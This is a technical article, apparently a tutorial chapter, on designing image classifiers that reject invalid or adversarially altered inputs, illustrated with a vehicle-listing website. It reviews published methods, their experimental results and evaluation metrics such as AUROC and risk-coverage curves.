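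The extra class works best for inputs like its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to write the invalid examples. They then trained smaller language models to sort text into two valid classes and a third class for everything else. One classifier separated toxic from harmless online comments, and another separated harmful from harmless chatbot answers, using only one category of harm from a larger collection.

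Mathematics problems and programming tasks were far from both, and the extra class rejected all of them at 95% coverage. The results for nearer texts were much less uniform. The table gives false-acceptance rates in per cent at 95% coverage:

| Known classes | Near-OOD texts | Confidence | Extra class, generated examples | Extra class, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Film reviews | 92.3 | 10.2 | 0.06 |
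| Online comments | ToxiGen statements | 92.8 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Chatbot answers | Other harms, first set | 89.7 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Chatbot answers | Other harms, second set | 93.4 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

Generated examples were much better than none, but real examples were better still. Even with real examples, the classifier let through half of the texts in the last row. The extra class can also reduce accuracy on valid inputs. In the third row, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.9% with generated examples. Some of the tests have the same problem as SNLI. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements, so a moderator might want the comment classifier to label them rather than reject them.

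*Outlier exposure* uses invalid examples without adding a class. It trains the network to give these examples equal probabilities for all known classes, so that its confidence on them is low. In a test by Li and colleagues, this improved the detection of most kinds of invalid image, but accuracy on valid images from unfamiliar conditions fell by more than 10%. The website could therefore reject more sofas but misclassify more sedans under snow.

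None of these methods rules out that someone could find images that the extra class misses by searching for them. Nguyen and colleagues retrained a digit classifier with fooling images as an extra class, but could still evolve new images that fooled it.

### Naming invalid classes in words

A *vision-language model*, such as OpenAI's CLIP, lets the designer describe invalid inputs instead of collecting them. Such a model learns from images with captions, and computes how well an image matches any piece of text. The designer gives it the names of the valid classes along with *negative labels*, which name other things, such as "sofa", "helicopter" and "toy car". The validity score is the share of the total probability that falls on the valid names:

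score = Σ over valid names of exp(match) / Σ over all names of exp(match)

Suppose a photograph of a toy matches "sports car" with a score of 8 and "toy car" with 9, and the other matches are negligible. The validity score is exp(8) / [exp(8) + exp(9)], or 0.27. Without the negative label "toy car", it would be 1.

The score adds up the matches for sports car and sedan, so confusion between them doesn't lower it. The method needs no retraining, so a designer can add "boat" as a negative label as soon as sellers start uploading boats. But negative labels must not describe valid images. "Garage" would be a bad choice because many sellers photograph their cars in one. The model must also have learned to distinguish the negative labels from the valid classes, and a close-up of a detailed toy may match "sports car" just as well as "toy car".

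### Joining two scores that need no invalid examples

A validity score alone doesn't tell the website what to do with photograph B, which certainly shows a vehicle but could be a sports car or a truck. Xia and Bouganis call the combined task *selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data* (SCOD). Their method, SIRC, starts with a score S1 that reflects whether the label is right, such as confidence, and adjusts it by a validity score S2:

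combined score = −(S1_max − S1) × [1 + exp(−b(S2 − a))]

S1_max is the highest value that S1 can take, so the first bracket measures doubt about the label. The second bracket is close to 1 for ordinary values of S2 and grows quickly when S2 is unusually low. The designer needs only valid images to set it up:

1. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of S2 on valid images.
2. Set a to the mean minus three standard deviations, and b to 1 divided by the standard deviation.
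3. Choose a threshold that accepts the desired share of valid images, and reject any input whose combined score is lower.

In the test with nine sources, the best version used the residual as S2 and *entropy* with its sign reversed as S1. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. This version accepted 30.1% of the invalid images on average, compared with 38.2% for entropy alone and 43.3% for confidence. It was almost as good as confidence at stopping wrong labels, accepting 54.0% of them rather than 52.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from far inputs. It accepted only 4.9% of noise but 58.9% of images from similar classes, almost the same as with confidence.

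SIRC is also less affected than ViM when the residual is unreliable. On frames from medical videos of the colon, the residual was worse than guessing. As a result, ViM accepted 44.6% of the frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. SIRC accepted 18.1%, less than one percentage point more than entropy alone.

For the website, neither confidence nor entropy is a good choice of S1, because photographs A and B have the same confidence and the same entropy. A designer could instead use −r(x), which accounts for the costs of different confusions. But multiplication then fails to reject photograph C, whose r(x) is only 0.012. Even if its validity score were six standard deviations below the mean, the second bracket would be about 21, and the product of 0.25 would still be below the rejection cost of 0.3. The site would publish the toy car because the classifier is so confident about which vehicle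 it resembles.

The optimal rule avoids this by adding the two risks. Narasimhan and colleagues turn it into a *plug-in estimator*, which means that they insert estimates where the rule requires true values. In the notation used for the website, their version for designers without invalid examples is:

reject if r(x) + w/S2(x) > threshold

Here w is the weight determined by the costs and the share of invalid inputs. S2 should estimate how many times more common inputs like x are among valid inputs than among invalid ones, so that 1/S2 estimates g(x).

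They tested this on ImageNet with equal numbers of valid and invalid images, and counted a false acceptance as three times as harmful as a wrong label. Averaged over rejection rates, their version with the residual did better than both SIRC and confidence on five of eight sources of invalid images, and worse than confidence on the other three. On photographs of faces, for example, its average loss was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for SIRC with the same score and 0.241 for confidence. A version that used the total size of the features as S2 did worse than confidence on all eight sources.

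These mixed results are understandable, because the formula is optimal only if S2 is a ratio of densities. Suppose S2 is about 100 for valid photographs and 50 for invalid ones. With the website's weight of 0.10, the second term would be 0.001 for valid photographs and 0.002 for invalid ones, too small to affect any decision. The designer has to convert a validity score to the right scale before adding it to an expected cost, and that conversion requires knowing something about invalid inputs.

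### Why valid examples are not enough

Franc and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. Valid examples alone, however many there are, cannot guarantee a nearly optimal rule, even when a method only has to choose between two rejection rules.

For example, a method might have to either accept or reject extreme close-ups on the two websites with identical training photographs. Accepting them lets in many toys on the site that receives toy cars, while rejecting them turns away genuine sellers on the site that receives sofas, for no benefit. More photographs of real vehicles would not help, because they don't show which invalid inputs each site will receive.

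The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee in every case, so assumptions can get around it. For example, if invalid inputs were spread evenly over all possible images, g(x) would depend only on how rare x is among valid ones, and density would be the right validity score. Feature distance relies on invalid inputs having unusual features, and negative labels rely on a list of the kinds of invalid input that will arrive. A designer who chooses one of these scores should check whether its assumption is plausible for the application.

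### What a sample of real inputs adds

A designer can replace some of the assumptions with data by recording what users submit. The recorded inputs include both valid and invalid ones, but they don't need to be labelled. Narasimhan et al. and Franc et al. both train a second classifier to distinguish this mixture from known valid examples, then correct for the valid inputs in the mixture.

On the website, photographs like C make up 0.1% of known valid photographs and 0.1225% of all uploads, so they are 1.225 times as common in the mixture. If π is the share of invalid uploads, the correction is:

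g = [1.225 − (1 − π)] / π = (1.225 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 12.25

The designer can work out π from the second classifier's output on photographs that are certainly valid, because these occur in the mixture only 1 − π times as often as among valid examples. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, builds the correction into the form of the function it fits to the network's features. It then adds the estimated g(x), suitably weighted, to the expected cost.

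They tested POSCOD on ImageNet with mixtures that were half invalid. They used up to 50% of each source's invalid images for training and tested on the rest. The table gives the same combined error as for ASH above, in per cent, averaged over the two near and the three far sources:

| Method | Invalid inputs in training? | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| Best SIRC version with an existing validity score | No | 15.0 | 9.2 |
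| Expected cost plus ASH | No | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| Estimated g(x) alone | Yes | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| POSCOD: expected cost plus estimated g(x) | Yes | 6.9 | 5.0 |

POSCOD more than halves the error on near inputs, where the methods trained without invalid examples barely improve on confidence. On its own, the estimate of g(x) is no better than confidence, so the gain comes from combining the two. However, the test favours POSCOD, because its training mixture came from the same source as the invalid test images, while the other methods were trained without any invalid images.

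The sum's success seems to depend more on a good estimate of g(x) and suitable settings than on the exact formula. When Franc and colleagues gave SIRC a g(x) learned from invalid examples and tuned its settings on the test images, its error was 6.6% on near inputs and 6.1% on far ones. The sum, tuned in the same way, reached 6.3% and 4.7%, though nobody could tune a real system like this.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested what happens when the sample is less representative, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When the invalid images in training and testing came from the same source, the version that learned from the mixture had the lowest loss on five of seven sources, even though only 10% of the mixture was invalid. When the sources differed, it had the lowest loss in only three of ten tests. In the other seven, one of their versions trained without invalid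 examples did better, so training on the wrong kind of invalid examples can be worse than using none.

Another problem for the website is that only 2% of its uploads are invalid, which makes g sensitive to small errors. If the second classifier overestimated how common an ordinary vehicle photograph is in the mixture by 2%, giving 1.00 instead of 0.98, its g would be 1 instead of 0. For a photograph with an r(x) of 0.25, that error alone would cause a wrong rejection. Sorting some uploads by hand avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers, but someone would have to look through about 5,000 to find 100 invalid photographs.

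A hundred invalid examples are too few to train a large network, but they are enough to calibrate an existing validity score. Suppose that 2% of the valid photographs and 12 of the 100 invalid ones have energies between 0 and 1. For photographs in this range, g is then about 0.12/0.02 = 6. The true share of invalid photographs that fall in this range is probably between 6% and 20%, which puts g between 3 and 10. The website should reject a photograph as clear as C whenever g exceeds 2.8, so this rough estimate is enough for a decision.

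The designer can also use the same examples to choose features. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best separated valid images from one particular kind of invalid image, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one kind made the score worse at detecting others. If sellers begin to upload images of boats, the designer will have to collect such images before relying on the old selection.

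## Choosing a design when inputs may be made to deceive

A validity score that works well on ordinary uploads can fail when someone has a reason to fool it. On the vehicle website, a dealer might want a sedan to appear among the sports cars, and a fraudster might want the label "truck" for a picture that advertises something else. Either could try to change the image enough to alter its label but too slightly for a person to notice.

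Such alterations can work because a class score adds up contributions from many numbers. A 32-by-32-pixel image in three colours contains 3,072 of them. If someone changed each number by an amount too small to see, and each change raised the score for "truck" by 0.002, the score would rise by about 6. The sofa in the first section scored −5 for sports car, −6 for sedan and −8 for truck. With 6 added to the truck score, the classifier would label the sofa "truck" with 94% confidence.

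The harm from an attack depends on the image the attacker starts with. On the website, a false acceptance does five times as much harm as the worst confusion between vehicles, so altered invalid images are the main concern. For a car that reads traffic signs, altered valid images matter more, because mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign can cause a crash.

### Why resisting altered vehicles does not stop altered sofas

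Until 2019, most research on altered images started from valid ones, and most research on invalid inputs ignored attackers. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) combined the two problems in *Better the Devil you Know*. They tested 11 networks trained on three image collections, and altered images from other collections to make the networks assign them a label chosen in advance. In their illustration for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, unaltered invalid images received an average confidence of 0.53. After alteration, the network classified them all as "cat" with a confidence of 1.00.

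Detectors built for ordinary invalid inputs gave little protection against inputs altered to deceive. Sehwag and colleagues tested two, which caught close to 85% of unaltered invalid images but missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. Altered invalid images also got past a commercial content-moderation service, and physical versions fooled traffic-sign classifiers.

The standard defence against altered valid images is *adversarial training*, in which developers alter the training images to make the network err and train it to give the right label anyway. This produces a *robust classifier*. Sehwag and colleagues found that, against some defences, including robust classifiers, altered invalid images received the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as altered valid ones. This is probably because adversarial training teaches the network to keep its label when a valid image, such as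 a photograph of a vehicle, is altered, but doesn't cover alterations to an invalid one, such as a photograph of a sofa.

Robust classifiers also make more mistakes on ordinary images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network used in *Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Detection* (Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, 2019) labelled 95.01% of unaltered images correctly, while the robust network used for comparison labelled 87.35% correctly. With the same loss of accuracy, the website would make about 77 more errors per 1,000 valid photographs. These errors would do as much harm as about 1.5 false acceptances if they were all confusions between sports cars and sedans, or about 15 if they were all confusions between cars and trucks.

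In return, the site would get protection only against alterations of roughly the size used in training. For handwritten digits, the robust classifier was trained on images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It erred on 8% of images altered within that limit, but on 94.1% when pixels could change by up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier erred on 53.1% of altered images even within its training limit of 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

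### A NULL label for altered images

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, proposed rejecting altered images instead of trying to recover their right labels. They add a class called NULL and train the network in three steps:

1. Train it briefly on unaltered images.
2. Measure how much alteration makes this network err. If changing at most 5% of the pixels is enough for 30% of the altered images, then an image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a target probability of 0.3 for NULL.
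3. Continue training on a mixture of unaltered and altered images, with a NULL target that grows with the size of the alteration.

The known classes share the rest of the probability. Let q be the target for the right label of an unaltered image, and let n be the NULL target. With K known classes, the targets for an altered image are:

- right label: q × (1 − n)
- each other known label: (1 − q) × (1 − n) / (K − 1)
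- NULL: n

For a moderately altered photograph of a sedan, with q = 0.9 and n = 0.6, the targets are 0.36 for sedan, 0.02 each for sports car and truck, and 0.60 for NULL. The NULL target has to rise gradually as the alteration grows, because a network that learned to reject every slight change would also reject ordinary photographs that differ a little from the training set.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the design against attackers who didn't have a copy of the network. Such attackers can build a substitute network and find images that fool it, which may also fool the target. Using this method, attackers with 150 labelled digits and no access to the target made an ordinary network assign their chosen label in 66% of cases when the alteration was 10% of the maximum, and in 78% at 20%.

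With the NULL label, none of the altered digits fooled the network, and accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly, from 99.35% to 99.46%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.77% to 97.37%, and alterations that changed every pixel slightly still fooled the network in up to about 10% of cases. The network usually gave slightly altered signs their original label and heavily altered ones the NULL label, so most mistakes came from signs altered by an intermediate amount.

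An attacker who can try again has a better chance than a 10% success rate suggests. If each upload had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 27% after three uploads and 88% after 20. Real attempts aren't independent, but limiting the number of rejected uploads per account would probably help as much as a moderately better network. Hosseini and colleagues also found that attackers learned little by sending altered images to the classifier and observing the labels, because the classifier labeled most of the images NULL.

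Their attackers never had the network itself, which is a serious gap if the website uses a published network that anyone can download. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a network trained on NULL examples may learn what valid inputs look like and reject everything else. But their NULL examples all began as digits or traffic signs, so they are weak evidence about whether such a network would reject a picture of a sofa.

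### A background class trained on altered invalid images

A designer who has examples of invalid inputs can use altered versions of them in training. The website could proceed as follows:

1. Collect invalid uploads, such as sofas, boats and flyers.
2. During training, alter each one within a fixed limit so that the current network is as likely as possible to call it a vehicle.
3. Train the network to label the altered image "none of these".
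4. Do the same with vehicles, but train the network to keep the right vehicle label.

Suppose the network gives an altered boat a probability of 0.1 for "none of these", the right answer. The usual penalty, −log p, is then 2.30, and it falls to 0.11 once that probability reaches 0.9. An unaltered boat might have had a penalty near zero from the start, so training on it would have changed the network very little.

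The NULL design increasingly rejects an altered sedan as the alteration grows, while a network with a robust background class is still meant to classify it as a sedan. The robust background class would suit the website better if it mostly received genuine photographs modified by image-editing apps, and the NULL design would suit it better if alterations usually meant fraud.

Sehwag and colleagues found that including a small number of altered invalid images in adversarial training made networks more robust, even to altered images from collections left out of the training. This is encouraging because an ordinary extra class often fails on unfamiliar kinds of invalid input. But the researchers describe the result as a first step, and an attacker can look for the kind of image the training covered worst.

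### One detector for each class

Yin and colleagues train a separate detector for each class instead of an extra class. The sports-car detector learns to say yes to real sports cars and no to images from other classes that someone has altered to resemble sports cars. In symbols, let h_k be the detector for class k, δ an alteration within the permitted limit, and L the −log p penalty, with 1 standing for "yes" and 0 for "no". Training minimises:

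average over x outside class k of [max over δ of L(h_k(x + δ), 0)] + average over x in class k of L(h_k(x), 1)

The maximum in the first term makes the detector train on the worst alteration the developers can find. If the detector gives an unaltered sedan a 20% chance of being a sports car, the penalty is only 0.22. If an alteration raises that chance to 80%, the penalty is 1.61, and training must reduce this penalty.

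Ordinary adversarial training alters images of every class, but here the images in the second term stay unaltered. The detector can't rely on one distinguishing detail, because the alterations will add that detail to the sedans. It has to learn more of what real sports cars look like.

The detectors can be used in two designs. In the *integrated* design, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the system rejects the image if the detector for that class gives it a score below a threshold. The *generative* design uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below the threshold.

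The following table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0:

| Photograph | Ordinary classifier's label | Detector scores: sports car, sedan, truck | Integrated design | Generative design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear sedan | Sedan | 2.1, 2.0, −4 | "Sedan" | "Sports car" |
| Sedan altered to pass for a truck | Truck | −1, 3, −0.5 | Reject | "Sedan" |
| Sofa altered to pass for a sports car | Sports car | −3, −5, −6 | Reject | Reject |

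The integrated design can only accept or reject the ordinary classifier's label, so it rejects the altered sedan even though the sedan detector recognises it. The generative design labels the altered sedan correctly but confuses the two kinds of car in the first photograph, which carries a penalty of 0.1 for the website.

On digits, the generative design did better than the integrated one when each faced the most effective attack that Yin and colleagues had found against it. It also remained fairly robust at the alteration limit of 0.4, where the robust classifier failed on 94.1% of images. Fooling the generative design on every digit required an average distance between the original and altered images of 4.40 or 5.65, depending on the training, compared with 3.68 for an earlier detector. Yin and colleagues caution that these distances are imprecise.

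The CIFAR-10 results were weaker. The robust classifier erred on 53.1% of altered photographs, and the generative design made about as many errors. The scoring favored the generative design, because Yin and colleagues count a rejected altered image as correctly handled and the robust classifier could not reject any. The integrated design could match the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, but then it made many more errors on altered ones.

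The detectors also varied in quality. The automobile detector scored a random real automobile above an altered image of something else 95.5% of the time, while the cat detector did the same for cats only 78.9% of the time. The cat detector's training set included dogs, and small alterations can probably make a detector mistake a dog for a cat more easily than a ship for a cat.

Developers can easily overestimate such detectors. Yin and colleagues trained one against an attack that changed pixels by one brightness step at a time. It ranked real images above altered ones 99.65% of the time when a test attack moved half a step at a time, but only 88.48% when it moved a tenth of a step. They also chose the best version of each CIFAR-10 detector by its results on the test images, so they make no claim about how well the detectors would do on new images.

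Each class needs its own network, so the ten-class generative classifier ran about ten times slower than a single network. Yin and colleagues estimated that training would take about 2.7 times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Three detectors would be practical for the website, but 1,000 would be hard to justify for ImageNet's classes. Some of Yin and colleagues' ImageNet detectors, trained against larger alterations, never became robust.

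*Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (2020) proposes a generative classifier that needs much less computation. It learns how an existing network's class scores are distributed within each class, and rejects inputs with unusual scores. It adds few parameters and loses almost no accuracy, and the paper reports that it rejects both out-of-distribution and altered images. But it uses only the scores, so if someone altered an image of a sofa until its scores were 3, 2 and 0, like those of the sports car in the first section, it could not distinguish the two.

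### Attacks aimed at the detectors

Many defences work well until the attacker takes them into account. On digits, the integrated design perfectly detected images altered to fool only the ordinary classifier. A realistic attacker would try to fool the detector as well, and Yin and colleagues also tested such attacks.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then independently tested the integrated design, along with 12 other published defences, and found stronger attacks against it. The researchers had initially expected the design to hold, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. But with a threshold that rejected 5% of unaltered images, its accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images fell from 30% to 11%. By comparison, the robust classifier in Yin's experiments classified about 47% correctly at the same alteration limit,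 without any detectors.

The published figures for the generative design deserve similar caution, because it relies on the same detectors. Tramèr and colleagues also got around an unrelated generative classifier among the 13 defences, so modelling each class separately isn't enough to make a design robust.

Nearly all the developers had already tested their defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. In every case, a stronger attack substantially reduced the accuracy the developers had reported. One defence had been added to a classifier that was already somewhat robust. Its accuracy on altered images fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the classifier had reached without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests can't be automated, because each has to be tailored to the defence. They found some evidence that one of the ideas behind these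 defences helps, and they don't claim that the others are worthless.

A designer should treat a developer's own robustness figures as an upper limit on how robust the detector is. If nobody outside the project has seriously tried to break the detector, it may still stop careless fraudsters, but it isn't a reason to remove other safeguards.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

It seems as though noticing that an image has been altered should be much easier than working out its original label. In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that the difference is smaller than it appears. Suppose a system accepts and correctly labels unaltered photographs. Suppose also that no alteration up to size d can make it publish a wrong label, because it either rejects the altered image or still labels it correctly. One could then build a classifier that never rejects and resists every alteration up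 to size d/2:

1. Take a photograph altered by at most d/2.
2. Search all images within d/2 of it for one that the system accepts. At least one exists, because the original photograph is within that distance.
3. Return the system's label for the accepted image. This image is at most d/2 + d/2 = d away from the original, so the label must be right.

The search would take far too long for the proof to provide a practical classifier, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. If someone reports a detector that stops nearly every alteration of up to 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, then a classifier that correctly labels nearly every image altered by up to 4 steps must be possible. If the best known classifiers fall far short of that, either the detector is a remarkable advance or no one has yet tested it against a strong enough attack.

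The argument still works if "wrong label" is replaced with "wrong class group". A website that only needs to keep altered cars from passing as trucks, and altered trucks from passing as cars, has to solve a problem about as hard as robustly distinguishing cars from trucks. It doesn't have to robustly distinguish sports cars from sedans, which is probably much harder, so tolerating confusion within a group makes detection easier. The proof doesn't directly cover altered sofas, because they have no correct vehicle label to recover.

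### When rejecting an altered image does harm

Hosseini and colleagues argue that rejecting a suspicious input is often safer than guessing. A hospital can repeat a medical test, and a self-driving car can ask the human driver to take over. This is a good argument if a second measurement or a person is available in time, and if the attacker, unlike someone carrying a gun past a camera, doesn't want the input to be rejected.

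Small alterations are also common without any attacker. Phones compress photographs, dealers add watermarks, and dust settles on lenses. If a test counts every rejected altered image as a success, a system can score perfectly by rejecting any image with the slightest alteration.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed *stratified rejection* costs to correct this. Rejecting a slightly altered valid input costs nearly as much as rejecting an unaltered one, and the cost falls as the alteration grows. For the website, one could set the cost of rejecting a genuine photograph altered by a brightness steps as follows:

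cost = 0.3 × (1 − a/8) for a up to 8, and 0 above that

Suppose an app has altered 1,000 genuine photographs by 2 steps, and the penalty is 0.225 for each rejection and 0.1 for each confusion between a sports car and a sedan. A system that rejects all the photographs makes no labelling errors but has a total penalty of 225. Another system labels 900 correctly, rejects 60 and confuses sports cars with sedans in the other 40, for a total penalty of 60 × 0.225 + 40 × 0.1 = 17.5. A measure that counts only wrong labels would rank the first system higher.

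The penalty for rejecting an altered image should fall quickly as the alteration grows if the people who alter images are also the ones affected by the rejection. A website that rejects a fraudster's altered upload harms only the fraudster. On a road, however, one person can put stickers on a sign that another has to drive past, so rejecting a heavily altered stop sign may be almost as harmful as rejecting a clean one. The NULL label's target probability similarly rises with the size of the alteration, but Hosseini and colleagues derived it from how easily their network made mistakes, not from the harm that a rejection does, so a designer would have to adjust it.

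### Does the generative design suit the website?

At first sight, the generative design fits the website's tolerances, because it doesn't seem to give meaningless images high scores. Yin and colleagues started with random noise and changed it until a classifier gave it a high score for a chosen class. The resulting images had the visible features of the class when they used the generative classifier, but remained unrecognisable when they used the robust one. Yin and colleagues say they didn't select the examples.

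If this held generally, an attacker would have to make noise look like a car before the site accepted it. But the experiment shows only what images with high scores look like, and the system accepts every image above its threshold. On digits, the threshold that accepted 95% of valid images was 3.6, which corresponds to a detector probability of 97%. On CIFAR-10 photographs it was −5, or less than 1%. To keep most valid photographs, the system therefore had to accept images that its detectors rated very unlikely to belong to the class. Noise might pass such a threshold well before it resembled any recognizable object.

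Yin and colleagues judged the noise images by eye and didn't measure how often their detectors accepted altered noise or altered pictures of objects outside the known classes. They trained each detector on altered images from the other known classes, so a sports-car detector's training images would have included sedans and trucks but no sofas. Their error rates also combine all wrong labels, including confusions between CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, which would cost the website ten times as much as confusing its two kinds of car.

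The design would suit the website better if it had one detector for each group of classes. The "car" detector would accept sports cars and sedans and reject altered trucks and altered invalid uploads. It wouldn't have to resist alterations that make a sedan pass for a sports car. If the cat detector's result is a guide, single-class detectors may be weakest against alterations of that kind. An ordinary classifier could then choose between the two kinds of car, and an attacker who fooled only that classifier would cause a harm of 0.1.

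Groups would also reduce computation. An application with 1,000 labels but only five possible actions would need five detectors instead of 1,000. However, a car detector has to cover more varied images than a sports-car detector and may accept more things that merely resemble a car. Yin and colleagues trained only detectors for single classes, so their results don't show whether this disadvantage outweighs the benefits.

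Before choosing any of these designs, the site should check how people actually deceive it. A fraudster can copy a photograph of a real truck from another advertisement instead of altering a picture of a sofa. That photograph is a valid input with the right label, so a vehicle classifier can't detect that the truck belongs to someone else. If 18 of 20 bogus advertisements used copied photographs, searching for duplicates would prevent far more harm than the most robust detector.

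## Setting the thresholds and testing the design

A classifier that can reject inputs needs at least one threshold, and moving it can matter more than finding a better score. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test images it classified correctly. The network rejected 74.6% of images of unfamiliar objects. Using energy instead of confidence raised this to 81.0%, while keeping confidence but accepting 99% of the correctly classified images lowered it to 39.0%.

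### Separate data for each step

The designer needs four separate collections of labelled images: one to train the classifier, one to calibrate its probabilities, one to set the thresholds and one for the final test. The last two must include invalid images, preferably from real uploads. Reusing images makes the results look too good, because the threshold that does best on one collection does so partly by luck.

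*Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule that sets a threshold for each class without estimates of how harmful errors and rejections are. The rule allows a threshold only if the classifier was right on no more than half of the images the threshold rejects, with some leeway for chance in small samples. For 100 rejected images, the limit is 57 correct. Among the allowed thresholds, the rule picks the one with the highest accuracy on accepted images. On one artificial dataset, the thresholds met the limit on the validation points, but the classifier was right on 61.5% of the test points they rejected.

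Their rule is useful if the costs are unknown. But it counts calling a sports car a sedan as a full error, so it would tend to reject photographs like A, which the website should label.

A designer has to calibrate classifiers before setting thresholds because the same threshold can have different effects on different classifiers. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues rejected every prediction with a probability below 0.8. On network traffic that included attacks, a decision tree gave every prediction a probability of 1 and so rejected none, while a logistic regression model rejected 62% of its predictions. They also chose 0.8 after looking at their experimental results, which a designer should avoid.

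### Setting both thresholds together

The website can set one threshold on a validity score and another on r(x), the lowest expected cost of any label. With perfect probabilities, the limit on r(x) would be 0.3 or lower, depending on the chance that the photograph is invalid. In practice, the designer can try pairs of thresholds on the threshold-setting images and add up the costs. These images usually include a larger share of invalid ones than real uploads do, so the counts have to be scaled to the real share. Here are invented results per 1,000 uploads, of which 20 are invalid:

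| Validity threshold | Limit on r(x) | Valid images rejected | Cost of wrong labels | Invalid images accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 76 |
| Loose | 0.2 | 75 | 17 | 5 | 64.5 |
| Strict | 0.3 | 50 | 27 | 3 | 57 |
| Strict | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 3 | 60 |

With the loose validity threshold, lowering the limit on r(x) to 0.2 saves money, mainly because it also rejects three invalid images. The strict threshold already rejects those images, so lowering the limit only rejects more vehicles. Choosing the limit on r(x) first and the validity threshold second would give a total of 60 instead of 57.

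The same search works for the rule that adds r(x) and a weighted g(x), except that the designer varies the weight and a single threshold. If a contract sets a minimum coverage or a maximum error rate, the designer discards the combinations that violate that limit.

### Two designs on the same test

Suppose two complete designs, with their thresholds fixed, now take the same final test of 9,000 valid and 1,000 invalid images. The results are again invented, and the costs are the website's:

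| Outcome | Cost each | Design A: number | Design A: cost | Design B: number | Design B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group confusion | 0.1 | 90 | 9 | 720 | 72 |
| Cross-group error | 1 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Valid image rejected | 0.3 | 900 | 270 | 450 | 135 |
| Invalid image accepted | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | | | 1,324 | | 497 |

Design A accepts five times as many invalid images as design B. Of the valid images each design labels, A gets 98.3% right and B gets 90.5%, but most of B's wrong labels confuse sports cars with sedans.

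Invalid images make up 10% of the test but only 2% of the website's uploads. Scaled to 10,000 real uploads, the total error penalties are about 553 for A and 363 for B. B would have the lower total even if nobody uploaded an invalid image, because its penalties on the 9,000 valid test images add up to 297, compared with 324 for A.

In a different application, a within-group confusion and a false acceptance might each cost 1, with the other costs unchanged. A's total cost on the original test would then be 605 and B's would be 985, so A would be the better choice. A would remain better unless more than about 27% of inputs were invalid.

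If a test report gives the four counts and the numbers of valid and invalid images tested, readers can apply their own costs and check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. For example, with 2% invalid uploads and the other website costs unchanged, A would have the lower cost only if a within-group confusion cost more than about 0.38, nearly four times the website's estimate.

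### What the usual measures hide

Research papers usually report other figures, most commonly the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of valid inputs accepted against the share of invalid inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random valid input scores higher than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

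*False acceptance at 95% coverage* is the share of invalid inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of valid ones. Papers often call it FPR95. Two invented validity scores show how much these measures can disagree:

| | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| Where invalid images fall | 90% below every valid image, 10% above every valid image | All above the lowest 8% of valid images and below the rest |
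| AUROC | 90% | 92% |
| False acceptance at 95% coverage | 10% | 100% |
| False acceptance at 90% coverage | 10% | 0% |

Score Q has the higher AUROC but accepts every invalid image at 95% coverage. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no application would use. Measuring false acceptance at 95% coverage avoids this problem, but it makes Q look worthless even though a website that could accept 90% coverage should prefer Q.

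Spratling points out that a system that rejected unknown classes well would score highly on both measures even if it labelled the accepted images at random. He also objects that researchers sometimes tune a method separately for each kind of invalid image, whereas a real system has to use the same settings for all of them.

The *risk-coverage curve* takes the labels into account. The designer sorts the test images by score, accepts them from the highest down, and plots the error rate among accepted images at each coverage. A curve plotted only on valid images leaves out false acceptances. If the curve counts accepted invalid images as errors, its shape depends on how many invalid images the test contains. The usual version also counts every error equally, as accuracy does. A designer who knows the costs can instead plot the total cost at each coverage and choose the lowest point.

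### The debate over a single figure

In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues argued that research on misclassified inputs and research on OOD inputs share the purpose of stopping a classifier's failures from doing harm. They wanted one evaluation that covers all sources of failure and accounts for the classifier's own accuracy. They compared methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve and found that plain softmax confidence did best overall.

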